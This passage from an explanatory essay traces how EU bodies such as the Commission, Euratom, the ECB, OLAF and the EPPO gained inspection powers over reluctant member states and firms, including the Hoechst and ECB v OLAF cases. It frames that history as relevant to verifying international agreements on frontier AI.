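# How European Union enforcement bodies gained investigative powers over reluctant member states, and what this means for international verification of frontier AI

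## What it means for a supranational body to inspect

The European Union (EU) consists of 27 states that have given some of their powers to common institutions by treaty. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes and enforces laws. National ministers in the Council adopt them, in most fields jointly with the elected European Parliament, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg rules on what they mean. Such bodies are called supranational because several states set them up and they can make decisions that bind those states, or people and firms inside them, without asking for each state's consent every time.

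A few of these bodies can also inspect, meaning they have the legal right to enter premises, examine records and question people in order to establish facts. States normally reserve this power for their own police, tax offices and regulators. The EU's members gave up that monopoly slowly, field by field, often after refusing at first. Their experience is relevant to governments that want an international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Such an agreement will need verification, the collection and checking of evidence that a party is complying, which requires states to admit outside inspectors.

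In most fields of EU law, national authorities still carry out the inspections. A French official checks a French farm, and the Commission checks that France is doing its job. Scholten, Luchtman and Schmidt (2017), in *The proliferation of EU enforcement authorities*, call this indirect enforcement. Under direct enforcement, an EU body itself monitors, investigates and punishes private parties. Direct enforcement existed at first only in competition law, the rules against cartels and abuse of market power. By their count, the number of EU authorities with such tasks rose from one in 1999 to eight in 2017. They attribute the growth partly to poor enforcement by national authorities and partly to the fact that a national inspector's authority stops at the border, while an EU body can gather evidence on both sides. These powers developed without an overall plan. Luchtman (2023), in *Setting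 the Scene*, writes that each power grew out of the tasks its holder already had, which is why the powers differ so much.

### The four main bodies

The Commission's competition department is the oldest of the four. The European Anti-Fraud Office, known by its French initials OLAF, is formally part of the Commission but investigates independently. The European Central Bank (ECB), which runs the euro's monetary policy, also became a bank supervisor after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) prosecutes fraud against the EU budget.

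| Body | Power took effect | Whom it inspects | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, as competition authority | 1962; present rules since 1 May 2004 | Firms, mainly those suspected of cartels or abuse of market power | Fines of up to 10% of yearly turnover |
| OLAF | 1999, using rules on spot checks from 1996 | Firms and people who receive EU money or owe it; EU institutions and their staff | Nothing; it reports and recommends |
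| ECB, as bank supervisor | 2014 | Banks in the euro area and in other EU states that choose to join | Fines of up to 10% of yearly turnover or twice the gain; higher capital; removal of managers; loss of the licence |
| EPPO | 2021 | People and companies suspected of crimes against the EU budget | Nothing itself; it prosecutes in national courts, which pass sentence |

Only two of the four bodies can punish on their own authority. OLAF is the weakest. Luchtman notes that OLAF cannot start recovery proceedings itself, so any action after its final report depends on another body, usually a national authority.

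### Whom, under which law, and by what force

All four bodies mostly inspect private parties. Their usual target is an "undertaking", the EU law term for any entity engaged in economic activity, though OLAF and the EPPO also pursue individuals. A government may still resent such a visit, perhaps because it owns the firm or fears that the inspectors will find something its own regulator missed.

Inspecting a government is different because the state's own agencies are under examination. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 72/2010* (2010) requires every member state to let Commission inspectors examine its aviation-security authority as well as its airports. The EU's *Procedures for investigations* allows Commission officials to inspect the public bodies that compile public statistics. If a public body resists, the Commission turns for help to the same government that the body belongs to.

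Administrative investigations, such as those by the Commission, OLAF and the ECB, can end in repayment, fines or recommendations, but not in a criminal conviction. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs competition cases, the Commission's fines are not "of a criminal law nature" (EUR-Lex, 2009), though Luchtman calls them punitive and they can reach a tenth of a company's turnover. The classification affects what investigators may do. The EPPO works under criminal law, and for offences that carry a maximum of at least four years in prison, states must let its prosecutors order or request house searches, asset freezes and the interception of messages, according to the EPPO Regulation on EUR-Lex. OLAF's investigations are administrative, but its reports can serve as evidence in a criminal trial on the same terms as a report by a national administrative inspector, so their value as evidence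 varies from country to country.

The right to enter is also separate from the power to force entry, and this is the most important distinction in the European cases. If the European Commission suspects a cartel and orders an inspection by formal decision, the company must submit to it, according to the Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections* (2024). Under Regulation 1/2003, a company that refuses can be fined up to 1% of its yearly turnover and charged daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. Commission officials cannot force their way in, however. If the company still refuses, the member state must give them the assistance they need, with police where appropriate.

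Some states require a judge to authorise the use of force in an inspection. The judge may check that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the planned force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask the Commission to explain its suspicions, but may not ask for its file or question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the decision is lawful. Inspecting a private home requires a national judge's authorisation in every member state.

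Luchtman says the Commission has compulsion but not coercion: it can make refusal expensive, but it cannot break a lock. The same is true of the ECB, because the 2013 regulation that gave the bank its supervisory tasks (EUR-Lex) has a nearly identical clause on the national judge. Springlex's *Authorisation by a judicial authority* (2024) shows that lawmakers used the formula again in 2024 for the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. OLAF has neither compulsion nor coercion. Under the 1996 regulation on spot checks (reproduced on Lexploria), member states must step in when a firm resists or evidence might disappear, but they do so under their own laws.

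Of the four bodies, the EPPO comes closest to having force of its own, because its prosecutors can give national police instructions that they must follow. These European Delegated Prosecutors are prosecutors in the member states who work for the EPPO under national procedure. But if one of them needs a search in a second member state and a judge there refuses a required authorisation, the request lapses. For all four bodies, only national authorities can enter premises against the occupant's will.

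### How a state can be reluctant

A government can resist an investigative power by voting against its creation. The Commission proposed the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) in July 2013. On 7 February 2017 the Council of the European Union recorded that its members were not unanimous, which would normally have ended the proposal. A week later, seventeen states asked to go ahead without the others under enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets at least nine member states adopt an EU law that binds only those taking part.

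That procedure also lets a reluctant state stay out. Denmark and Ireland remain outside the EPPO under treaty opt-outs. Hungary stayed out for years under Viktor Orbán's government, until a new government reversed course in 2026 (Wahl, *Hungary joins EPPO*, 2026). Staying out gave Hungary only temporary protection, because the EPPO may prosecute offences involving EU funds committed there since 1 June 2021, the day it began operating elsewhere (Telex, *Hungary joins European Public Prosecutor's Office*, 2026).

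A state that has accepted a supranational body's powers can still deny it the people it needs to use them. The EPPO depends on governments to nominate candidates for its posts. According to its *Hungary* entry, the start of operations there depends on the appointment of a Hungarian European Prosecutor from a list of three candidates that Hungary must supply. A slow government could delay the start without refusing anything, and it could delay police help in the same way. OLAF's position is worse because in some countries, Luchtman reports, it is unclear which national authority is supposed to work with it. The EU introduced a network of national contact offices to fix this, but their powers vary widely.

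Finally, a state can claim the case for its own courts. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2017/1939* (2017) bars national authorities from pursuing the same criminal conduct once the EPPO has taken it up, but leaves room for dispute over whether the EPPO was entitled to take the case. A suspect's immunity under national law raises a similar difficulty, because the European Chief Prosecutor has to ask for it to be lifted through that country's own procedure. The Commission faces less difficulty in competition law, where it can take over a case that a national authority has already begun.

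### What EU law can do about it

A member state may lawfully vote against giving an EU body a power, or stay out where the treaties allow it, but it usually may not refuse to help a body that already has the power. EU law uses different mechanisms for these two kinds of resistance.

Whether an EU body can be given a new power depends on the legal basis, the treaty article that authorises an EU law and sets whether member states decide by majority or unanimously. Every EU law needs a legal basis because powers that the treaties do not give the EU stay with its member states. Under the usual majority rule, a law passes if 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. Under unanimity, a single government can block it.

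Several of the powers in the table could be created only by unanimous vote. The 1996 regulation on spot checks was based on Article 235 of the treaty then in force, a reserve clause that required unanimity and covered goals for which the treaties gave no specific power. The ECB's supervisory role is based on Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which also requires unanimity, according to the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013). The competition rules of 2003 and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2223* (2020), which strengthened OLAF, needed only a majority. A government that dislikes a proposal therefore has good reason to contest its legal basis before its contents.

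Once an EU body has the power to inspect, two doctrines of the Court of Justice prevent a member state from using national law to avoid a duty to assist. Under direct effect, which the Court established in 1963, people and firms can rely on sufficiently clear rules of EU law in national courts. Under primacy, established in 1964, a national court must set aside national law that conflicts with EU law. National judges routinely apply primacy, but the constitutional courts of Germany and Poland have both ruled against EU institutions on the ground that it has limits.

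Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union sets out the duty of sincere cooperation, which obliges member states to help the EU carry out its tasks and to refrain from anything that could jeopardise its objectives. Regulations turn this general duty into specific ones, such as sending the police when the Commission asks.

Disputes over these inspections end up at the Court of Justice. A national court that is unsure what an EU rule means can refer the question there, and a court of last instance generally must. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) explains two judgments of 8 September 2026 that clarified what happens when a court of last instance gets EU law wrong. The state may owe damages, but only if the court broke a rule meant to give rights to individuals, and a wrongful failure to refer is not enough alone. A Romanian farmer who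 had claimed aid for 264.71 hectares, of which inspectors accepted 180.62, could not meet that test because the rules on measuring farmland exist to protect the EU's money. On that reasoning, private lawsuits will do little to enforce the rules that protect the EU budget, so that work falls to the Commission.

The Commission's tool is the infringement procedure. According to the European Commission's *Infringement procedure*, it opens with a letter of formal notice, to which the state usually has two months to reply. The Commission then sends a formal request to comply, called a "reasoned opinion", which usually gives the state another two months. Only then can the Commission go to the Court. If the state loses and still does not comply, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a lump sum, a daily payment or both. The Court sets the amount according to the seriousness and duration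 of the breach and the state's ability to pay. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 shortened this second round by dropping the reasoned opinion. According to *Old Dog Learns New Tricks*, a study of these penalties, the Commission now routinely asks for both kinds of payment and no longer drops a pending case because the state has complied late.

The procedure is used often. The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026) reports 874 new cases and 499 closed ones in the year to 31 July 2026. It also reports 332 informal dialogues before any formal step, 74% of which resolved the problem.

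Infringement proceedings are slow, though. Member states had until October 2024 to write the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive into national law, and the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court over it only on 8 July 2026 (The News International, *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules*, 2026). That pace may be tolerable for a missing statute, but an inspector waiting outside a building where someone may be deleting files needs the police the same morning. A fine on the state two years later can make the government more likely to help next time, but it cannot recover files deleted while the government obstructed the inspection.

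### The limits for national security

The treaties also give states lawful grounds to refuse. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016), no state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. A state may also take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of and trade in arms, munitions and war material. The arms clause applies to a list of products that the Council drew up on 15 April 1958 and can change only by unanimity. The information clause has no such list, so in principle it can cover any document.

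Both clauses of Article 346 depend on what the state itself considers necessary, but the Court of Justice has not treated this as unlimited discretion. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the mass retention of phone and internet data, it held that a national-security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. If the Commission or another government suspects abuse of Article 346, it can go directly to the Court, which rules behind closed doors. The state still makes the first judgment and keeps the documents during the dispute.

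The four bodies seldom encounter these clauses because price-fixing, subsidy fraud and bank capital are mostly commercial matters, but an inspector who asked for a weapons programme's files would encounter them immediately.

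## 1951 to 1989: the first inspectors, in coal and steel, nuclear material and competition

The first European inspectors worked in industries with an obvious military side. Coal and steel had supplied both world wars, and on 18 April 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty that put both industries under a joint executive, the High Authority. It could act against cartels and unlawful prices, influence production in a shortage or a glut, and collect a levy from producers. For this it needed figures that companies might have reason to misstate. When asked how the High Authority could enforce its limits on how companies financed new plant, French officials pointed to its power to obtain and check information and to its heavy fines.

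### Borrowing the tax inspector's powers

Article 47 of the Coal and Steel Treaty let the High Authority obtain the information it needed and have "any necessary checks made", but it did not describe what an inspector could do on arrival. Article 86 gave the High Authority's officials the same rights in each state as that state's own tax officials, as far as their task required, according to the text reproduced by CVCE (1997), an archive on European integration. The High Authority had to tell the state about each mission and the status of the people it was sending. National officials could go along if either side asked.

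This must have made the power easier to accept, since no government had to admit an inspector with wider rights than its own tax office had. The comparison with a tax office also suited the High Authority's work, because it collected a levy that PACE's *Activities of the Community* (1953), a report on the institution's first months, describes as the first European tax.

Under the treaty, a company that evaded a decision under Article 47 faced a fine of up to 1% of its yearly turnover, or daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, the same percentages that apply to competition inspections today. If it did not pay, national authorities collected the money through their ordinary procedures. A minister in each country had to order enforcement after checking only that the High Authority's decision was authentic, and only the Court of Justice could suspend enforcement.

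The High Authority could also act against a state that broke its obligations, first by recording the breach and setting a deadline for compliance. If the state missed the deadline or lost its appeal to the Court, the High Authority could, with the agreement of two thirds of the Council, suspend payments to it or authorise the other members to take countermeasures.

An early dispute showed how much Article 86 left unclear. In October and November 1958, three experts spent more than two weeks at Acciaieria e Tubificio di Brescia, an Italian company that made steel in one division and engineering equipment in another. The visit broke off when they asked for accounts covering both divisions. The company replied that it had shown them everything about steel and that the High Authority had no right to see the rest. In April 1959 the High Authority ordered it to produce all its books, arguing that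 a mixed company's accounts could not be separated.

The company sued, and an Advocate General, an independent lawyer whose opinion does not bind the Court, advised the judges. In *Opinion of Mr Advocate-General Roemer*, Roemer (1960) argued that Article 47 determined whether an inspection was allowed, while Article 86 governed only how inspectors carried it out. Giving inspectors a tax official's powers therefore did not give the High Authority a tax office's freedom to inspect whenever it liked.

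Roemer then distinguished the High Authority's levy checks from its searches for cartels and illegal prices. German tax officials could examine a company's books without any sign of wrongdoing, and French ones could arrive unannounced. He thought the High Authority could do the same when checking its levy. When looking for cartels or illegal prices, it had to use the mildest effective means, which normally meant asking for information first and inspecting only if the answer was missing or doubtful. It could not examine documents from outside the steel business unless there was a particular reason to suspect the accounts. Roemer thought the 1959 decision went too far on each of these points. His distinction between routine checks and checks based on suspicion matters for any inspection system, because an inspector with routine powers never has to reveal what it suspects or how it found out.

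The High Authority did not need a large staff of its own. The European Court of Justice, in *Macchiorlati Dalmas & Figli SAS v High Authority of the ECSC* (1966), let it send private inspectors and choose them freely, and limited the judges' review to the results of the checks. (This is the Court of Justice under its everyday name.)

A determined company could still frustrate an inspection. The European Commission, which had by then taken over the High Authority's work, describes one attempt in its *Commission Decision of 27 July 1977* (1977). On 25 August 1976, officials of Germany's Federal Cartel Office visited the steelmaker Stahlwerke Röchling-Burbach and asked for certain files. The company withheld them, arguing that the German office had no authority over steel. When Commission investigators came for the same files in September, the files were gone, and the managers said they had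 ordered them destroyed. The managers promised a written explanation but never supplied it.

The Commission suspected that the papers were somewhere else. Eleven months after the German visit it ordered the company to produce them, naming documents such as "the 'forging' agreement", and its officials delivered the decision in person immediately before the new inspection. The company had used the boundary between two regulators to gain about two weeks, which was enough. In 1984 the Commission judged it necessary to define the powers of coal and steel inspectors itself, in *Commission Decision No 379/84/ECSC* (1984).

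### Nuclear material

Inspection of nuclear material went further. In March 1957 the same six states signed the treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Its safeguards chapter, Articles 77 to 85 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), requires the Commission to satisfy itself that users do not divert ores, source materials and special fissile materials (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) from their declared purposes. As in an audit, operators describe their installations to the Commission and keep records of the material they hold, and inspectors compare those records with the material on site.

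The Commission must consult a state before first sending an inspector there. That consultation covers all the inspector's later assignments, so the government cannot rely on it for notice of each visit. Inspectors then have access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone whose job involves the material or equipment under safeguards. The state may ask for its own officials to accompany them, but those officials may not delay or obstruct the inspectors.

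If a plant operator or a government opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice for an order to enforce it. The President has three days to decide. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself, as a written decision, and seek the President's approval afterwards. The state's authorities must then ensure that the inspectors can enter the places named in the order. Any physical force still comes from national authorities, as with the four bodies described earlier, but the order does not need a national judge's approval.

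The consequences of a violation depend on who must correct it. Under Article 82 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, inspectors report infringements to the Commission, which may direct the member state to end them by a fixed date. If the state does not comply, the Commission or another state concerned can take the matter directly to the Court, without the exchange of letters that opens an ordinary infringement case.

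Under Article 83 the Commission can also punish the operator. The sanctions, from mildest to most severe, are a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administrators whom the Commission and the state appoint jointly, and the partial or total withdrawal of nuclear material. An appeal suspends the sanction unless the European Court of Justice orders otherwise. So after the Commission acted against a nuclear fuel company in August 1990 and named people to carry out its decision, it had to ask the Court to order immediate enforcement.

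Article 84 exempts material for defence needs from safeguards only while it is undergoing special processing for that purpose, or afterwards while it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. The same article forbids discrimination according to the material's intended use. Material bound for a weapon is therefore subject to inspection until the special processing starts, and a state with a weapons programme must still open its civil plants. Article 346, the general security clause, leaves far more to the state's own judgment. Once material enters military processing, Euratom inspectors cannot follow it, and other governments have to rely on the owner's word.

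Governments agreed to all this, though far milder inspections had caused trouble in steel, in large part because they needed nuclear fuel. In the 1950s Western Europe had few sources of enriched uranium other than the United States, which supplied it for peaceful use and wanted proof that it was used only for that. American agreements with individual countries gave American officials inspection rights. Euratom would let governments keep the supply while replacing the American inspectors with European ones, and in a 1958 agreement the United States accepted Euratom's checks in place of its own. The treaty already provided for such an arrangement, since Article 77 also requires the Commission to verify compliance with safeguarding commitments that the Community makes to outside states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the worldwide inspectorate founded in 1957, was not yet an alternative.

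The rules also applied to all six members. West Germany had renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons on its territory in 1954, and common inspections spared it a regime aimed at Germans alone. France, which was moving towards a bomb, gained insight into the German nuclear industry while keeping its own weapons work out of inspectors' reach under Article 84. These motives fit Rasmussen's argument in *Between Constraints and Innovation* that the founders designed the 1957 treaties with national governments at the centre. Euratom's inspectors had strong rights, but only within limits that the governments had set to suit themselves.

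### Regulation 17

In 1957 the six created the European Economic Community alongside Euratom, with rules against cartels and abuse of market power across the whole economy. The treaty left the means of enforcing these rules to a later law, the Council of the European Economic Community's *Regulation No 17* (1962), which ministers adopted on 6 February 1962.

Article 14 of the regulation allowed Commission officials to examine a company's books and business records, take copies, ask for explanations on the spot, and enter any premises, land and vehicles. A company could turn away officials who had only a written authorisation, but it had to submit to an investigation ordered by formal decision. Both documents had to state the subject and purpose of the investigation. The Commission had to inform the national competition authority beforehand and, for a formal decision, consult it. If the company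 resisted, the state had to give the officials the help they needed.

One of several reasons governments accepted this was the voting timetable. The Council had to adopt the enforcement rules unanimously during the first three years after the treaty took effect in January 1958, but after that it needed only a qualified majority. By 1962 a single government could no longer block the rules, so a reluctant one did better to bargain over their contents.

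*The drafting and the role of Regulation 17*, a history of the negotiations whose subtitle calls the result a hard-fought compromise, finds that the treaty's competition articles owed much to France, while the procedure came mainly from German legal and economic thinking. Tensions remained, but the governments shared the aim of creating a competition culture in Europe. German influence is also visible in the inspection powers. The German cartel law that Roemer quoted in 1960 already let the cartel authority demand information and examine business records during working hours.

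It probably helped that a strict ban on cartels was new to most of the six, so few national regulators stood to lose authority. The regulation also relied heavily on companies coming forward, and inspections were for those that did not. Companies had a reason to come forward because an agreement that restricted competition could normally obtain an exemption only if its parties had notified the Commission.

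Regulation 17 set mild penalties for obstruction. The Coal and Steel Treaty had used percentages of turnover, but Regulation 17 used fixed sums. Its daily payment could not exceed 1,000 units of account (an accounting currency that later became the ecu and then the euro), which was trivial for a large company. Penalties for obstruction were not based on turnover again until Regulation 1/2003 replaced Regulation 17.

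National Panasonic was the first company to challenge the new power in court, after Commission officials inspected its British offices without warning in 1979. It argued that the Commission should have asked for its cooperation before ordering an inspection. In June 1980 the Court ruled that the Commission could choose either route depending on the case, which made surprise inspections lawful. The Commission later described its methods in a booklet for general readers (European Commission, 1985). In 1987 a much larger company refused to let Commission officials in.

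### Hoechst

By January 1987 the Commission suspected that producers of PVC and polyethylene, two common plastics, were fixing prices and sharing out sales quotas. It planned inspections at several of them, including Hoechst, a chemical company based in Frankfurt. *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Hoechst v Commission* (1989) describes what happened there.

The Commission adopted a formal decision on 15 January. Its officials tried to begin the inspection on 20, 22 and 23 January, and each time Hoechst turned them away, saying that it was a search and was unlawful without a judge's warrant. The Commission sent a telex threatening a penalty of 1,000 ecus a day. Hoechst repeated its position, and the Commission imposed the penalty on 3 February.

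The Commission had asked Germany for help, as the regulation required. The Federal Cartel Office applied to the local court in Frankfurt for a search warrant, but on 12 February the court refused because it had seen no facts that would justify suspecting a cartel. The refusals by Hoechst and the court stopped the inspection, even though European law obliged the company to submit and Germany to assist.

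On 16 February, Hoechst asked the Court of Justice to suspend the Commission's decisions during the case. The Court's President refused on 26 March. On 31 March the Federal Cartel Office obtained a warrant from the same Frankfurt court, this time issued directly in the Commission's name, and the inspectors carried out the inspection on 2 and 3 April. Hoechst owed a penalty of 55,000 ecus for the 55 days from 6 February to 1 April.

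The inspectors had arrived 72 days late. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Hoechst removed any papers, but it knew the subject of the inquiry throughout, and 55,000 ecus would have been a small price for a company with something to hide. Under the Euratom procedure, the President of the Court would have had to decide within three days. Other companies in the same investigation behaved differently. Dow's Dutch subsidiary was inspected on 20 and 21 January and asked the court in March to halt the inquiry, according to an order of the European Court of Justice.

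### Who decides and who forces the door

The Court dismissed Hoechst's claims on 21 September 1989, but it did not accept the Commission's argument that its officials could search without national help and without following national procedure. The judges called this a "misinterpretation" of Article 14, though one that did not make the Commission's decision against Hoechst unlawful.

On the Court's reading, inspectors' powers depend on how the company behaves. If it submits to a formal decision, they can choose which rooms to enter, ask to see documents, and have staff show them the contents of any furniture they point to. They may look for material they could not have identified in advance, because otherwise a company could defeat the visit by staying silent. They may not force a cupboard open, make staff give them access, or search without the management's permission.

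If the company resists, the officials can search only with the help of the national authorities and under national procedure. The Commission may request that help in advance. The state chooses the procedure, as long as the Commission's action remains effective.

That left the question of how much a national judge may examine before authorising force. The Court's answer set limits that still bind national judges in competition cases. They may check that the inspection decision is authentic and that the coercive measures sought are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but the Commission decides whether the inspection is needed, subject to review only by the Court of Justice. The Frankfurt court had refused in February because it had seen too little evidence of a cartel, but under this ruling only the Court of Justice could review the Commission's decision on that ground. Less than a month later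 the Court applied the same reasoning in Dow's case.

The division serves both sides. If every local court could reassess the evidence, inspectors might enter the premises of one cartel member but not another, giving the second company time to react. Governments keep foreign officials from using force on their soil. Luchtman and Vervaele, in *Comparison of the legal frameworks*, found that arrangement in all four systems they compared, which covered competition, banking, financial markets and fraud. They interpreted it as recognition that states need to keep oversight of what EU authorities do on their territory.

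### The objection that companies got too little protection

Hoechst's main complaint was that a search requires a judge's warrant beforehand. The company relied on the inviolability of the home, which is protected by the laws of the member states and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Similar worries had followed the Panasonic case. A law-journal note, *National Panasonic (UK) Ltd v. Commission of the European Communities*, referred to "warrantless searches" in its title and argued for more protection. The Commission answered that a company could challenge an inspection decision before the court in Luxembourg and ask for a quick suspension, which it considered equivalent to the protection of a warrant.

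The Court held that European law protects people's homes but not business premises, because national laws differed too much on how far a company's offices should be protected. It added that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights concerns personal freedom, and that there was no case law from the European Court of Human Rights to suggest otherwise. Companies instead had a general right to protection against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention, which every member state recognised in some form. The Commission's duty to state the subject and purpose of an inspection served that right by letting a company judge how far it had to cooperate. The judges found the Commission's reasons in this case very general and "open to criticism", but upheld them.

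Hoechst asked the Court to reduce the payment because it had acted on principle, but the Court refused. The company had declined to cooperate at all, rather than objecting only to particular steps as excessive, and a European decision binds its addressee until a court annuls or suspends it.

The part of this answer that relied on Article 8 did not last. In April 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case in which French competition officials had searched the offices of the road builder Colas Est and other companies. As Wolters Kluwer's *Strasbourg's Long Shadow* explains, the court confirmed that companies can rely on Article 8 for their premises, and found a violation because no judge had ordered the search and no police officer had supervised it. Hoechst had been right that business premises deserved this protection, although its own inspection had in the end taken place under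 a warrant.

The division of labour between national and EU courts survived, and so did the more practical part of the complaint. A company facing a forced inspection must split its challenge between a national judge, who cannot review whether the inspection is necessary, and the EU courts in Luxembourg, which may not rule until long after the inspectors have left with their copies. *Multi-level administration, inspections and fundamental rights*, an article published in 2021, argues that review after the inspection still falls short of the standard set by the European Court of Human Rights, especially where European and national authorities act together.

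## 1988 to 2026: OLAF and fraud against the EU budget

A cartel overcharges customers in several countries, so most governments gain something when an outsider investigates it. Governments have weaker reasons to help investigate fraud against the EU budget. National authorities pay out most EU subsidies and collect the customs duties that belong to the EU, but when a farmer or an importer cheats, most of the loss falls on the other member states. The home government has to work to recover the money, and the case sometimes embarrasses it.

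In May 1986 a company shipped two consignments of Yugoslav maize from Greece to Belgium under papers that declared it Greek, which avoided the levy on imports from outside the Community. The Commission concluded that Greek civil servants had helped and that senior officials had then produced false documents to hide the fraud. Greece neither paid the levy nor prosecuted anyone, so the Commission sued it. On 21 September 1989, the same day as its Hoechst ruling, the Court of Justice held that national authorities must pursue breaches of Community law with the same diligence as breaches of comparable national law. The Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, made a similar duty explicit for fraud against the budget.

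### The fall of the Santer Commission

In 1988 the Commission created an anti-fraud unit known by its French initials, UCLAF. It was a small team in the Commission's Secretariat-General that coordinated national investigators. In the mid-1990s UCLAF gained the right to open inquiries on its own initiative, and in 1996 Regulation 2185/96 gave the Commission a general right to carry out spot checks on companies in any member state. But UCLAF still answered to the Commission's hierarchy, which was awkward when the suspects were Commission officials or their contractors.

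In December 1998 Paul van Buitenen, an assistant auditor at the Commission, gave members of the European Parliament a file on fraud and favouritism that he thought his superiors were ignoring. The Commission suspended him on reduced pay. In the same month Parliament refused to approve the accounts for 1996, and in January 1999 a motion to dismiss the Commission, then led by Jacques Santer, failed by 293 votes to 232. As part of a compromise with Parliament, the Commission accepted an inquiry by five independent experts.

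The experts reported on 15 March 1999. They found that Édith Cresson, the research commissioner, had shown favouritism in hiring her dentist as a scientific adviser, and that commissioners had lost control of programmes they were supposed to run. They found no commissioner who had personally profited from fraud, but wrote that it was becoming "difficult to find anyone who has even the slightest sense of responsibility". All twenty commissioners resigned that night.

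OLAF replaced UCLAF on 1 June 1999, eleven weeks after the Santer Commission resigned. It remained a department of the Commission, but its director-general may not take instructions on investigations from anyone and may sue the Commission if it threatens that independence. A committee of five outsiders monitors the office's independence. No single government could block the founding regulation, because the Amsterdam Treaty, in effect since 1 May, had created a new legal basis for anti-fraud measures that required only a majority of governments.

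The scandal concerned the EU's institutions, not its member states. OLAF likewise got strong new rights inside the institutions, but in the member states it mostly inherited the powers of the 1996 regulation, which governments had agreed unanimously and tied closely to their own laws.

### Inquiries inside the EU's own institutions

In an internal investigation, OLAF has a right of "immediate and unannounced access" to an EU institution's premises and to any relevant information it holds. OLAF can copy documents and data, take custody of them if they might disappear, and inspect the institution's accounts. EU staff must cooperate.

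Practice is less uniform, as each institution adopts its own decision on the terms of cooperation. By 2017 there were more than 60 such decisions. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the application of Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013* (2017), a review of the law that then governed OLAF, found that some departed from the agreed model, mainly over the duties to cooperate and to supply information. A 2013 arrangement required OLAF to give the European Parliament at least 48 hours' notice before entering its premises, which is hard to reconcile with unannounced access. Institutions also disagreed about whether OLAF could enter the offices of their members, as opposed to those of their staff.

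The European Central Bank went further and tried to keep OLAF out. In October 1999 it adopted a decision that made its internal audit department solely responsible for investigating fraud at the bank. The Commission challenged the decision in Case C-11/00. The ECB argued that the treaty guaranteed its independence, which an outside investigator could compromise. It also argued that fraud at the bank would not affect the Community's financial interests because the bank had its own budget, and that its own controls made OLAF unnecessary.

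The Court of Justice rejected all of this on 10 July 2003 and annulled the decision. It held that the Community's financial interests cover the money of every body that the treaties create, whether or not that money passes through the general budget. It also held that the ECB's independence protects it from political pressure when it carries out its own tasks, but does not place it outside Community law. The court found that the bank had not shown how a fraud inquiry would interfere with monetary policy. On the same day the European Investment Bank lost a parallel case.

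The ECB adopted new rules in 2004 that let OLAF investigate the bank, with a narrow exception. For a few kinds of sensitive information, such as monetary policy decisions less than a year old, the Executive Board decides whether releasing it would seriously harm the bank's work. A listed exception is much easier to police than a general claim of independence, because OLAF can tell what falls outside it.

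### When a company refuses a check

OLAF conducts external investigations mainly at companies in the member states, and sometimes in countries outside the EU that have agreed to them. The 1996 regulation allows it to carry out a check to detect serious or cross-border irregularities, when a state's own controls need reinforcement, or when a government requests one.

Before 2021, if OLAF suspected a company of claiming a subsidy for machines it never bought, a check would usually begin with OLAF's director-general signing an authorisation that named the subject, purpose and legal basis. OLAF notified the national authorities, whose officials could take part. At the company, OLAF's investigators had the same access as a national administrative inspector, so they needed a court order to copy a hard drive if the national inspector would have needed one.

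If the manager then refused to let them in, they could not force entry or fine the company, and they could not seal the office overnight as competition inspectors can. *OLAF Investigations in a Multi-Level System*, an article from Utrecht University's research on EU enforcement, concedes that OLAF may look like a "toothless tiger" at first glance. Its investigators depended on whatever help the member state could give under its own rules. If national law gave officials no power to force an administrative check, the check could not go ahead, though the national authorities might find another way to secure the evidence.

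The courts changed part of this before legislators did. Sigma Orionis, a French company that had received EU research grants, argued that OLAF should have obtained a French judge's authorisation before inspecting it. In May 2018 the EU's General Court, where most challenges by companies start, disagreed. It held that national procedure applies when a company resists an inspection, and Sigma Orionis had not resisted.

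Regulation 2020/2223, in force since January 2021, wrote this into OLAF's law. Companies now have an explicit duty to cooperate. If a company submits to a check, EU law governs it, and OLAF is no longer limited to the access a national inspector would have. If the company refuses entry, conceals information or obstructs the check, the national authorities must help OLAF without undue delay, still acting under their own procedures. They must involve the police where appropriate and apply for a judge's authorisation if national law requires one.

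This is close to the Hoechst division of labour, except that OLAF still cannot threaten a fine. Refusal also moves the check back under national procedure, so a company with something to hide may do better to refuse in a state where procedures are slow or weak. The Commission can respond by excluding the company from future EU funding, which is serious for a company that depends on grants but trivial for one that has already spent its only subsidy. The refusal may also attract a prosecutor.

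The 2020 law also let OLAF inspect privately owned devices that people use for work, but only to the extent that national inspectors may. OLAF can now find out through national authorities who holds a bank account and, where strictly necessary, obtain transaction records. Previously it could read only the bank statements that a company had on its premises.

### How much help national authorities gave

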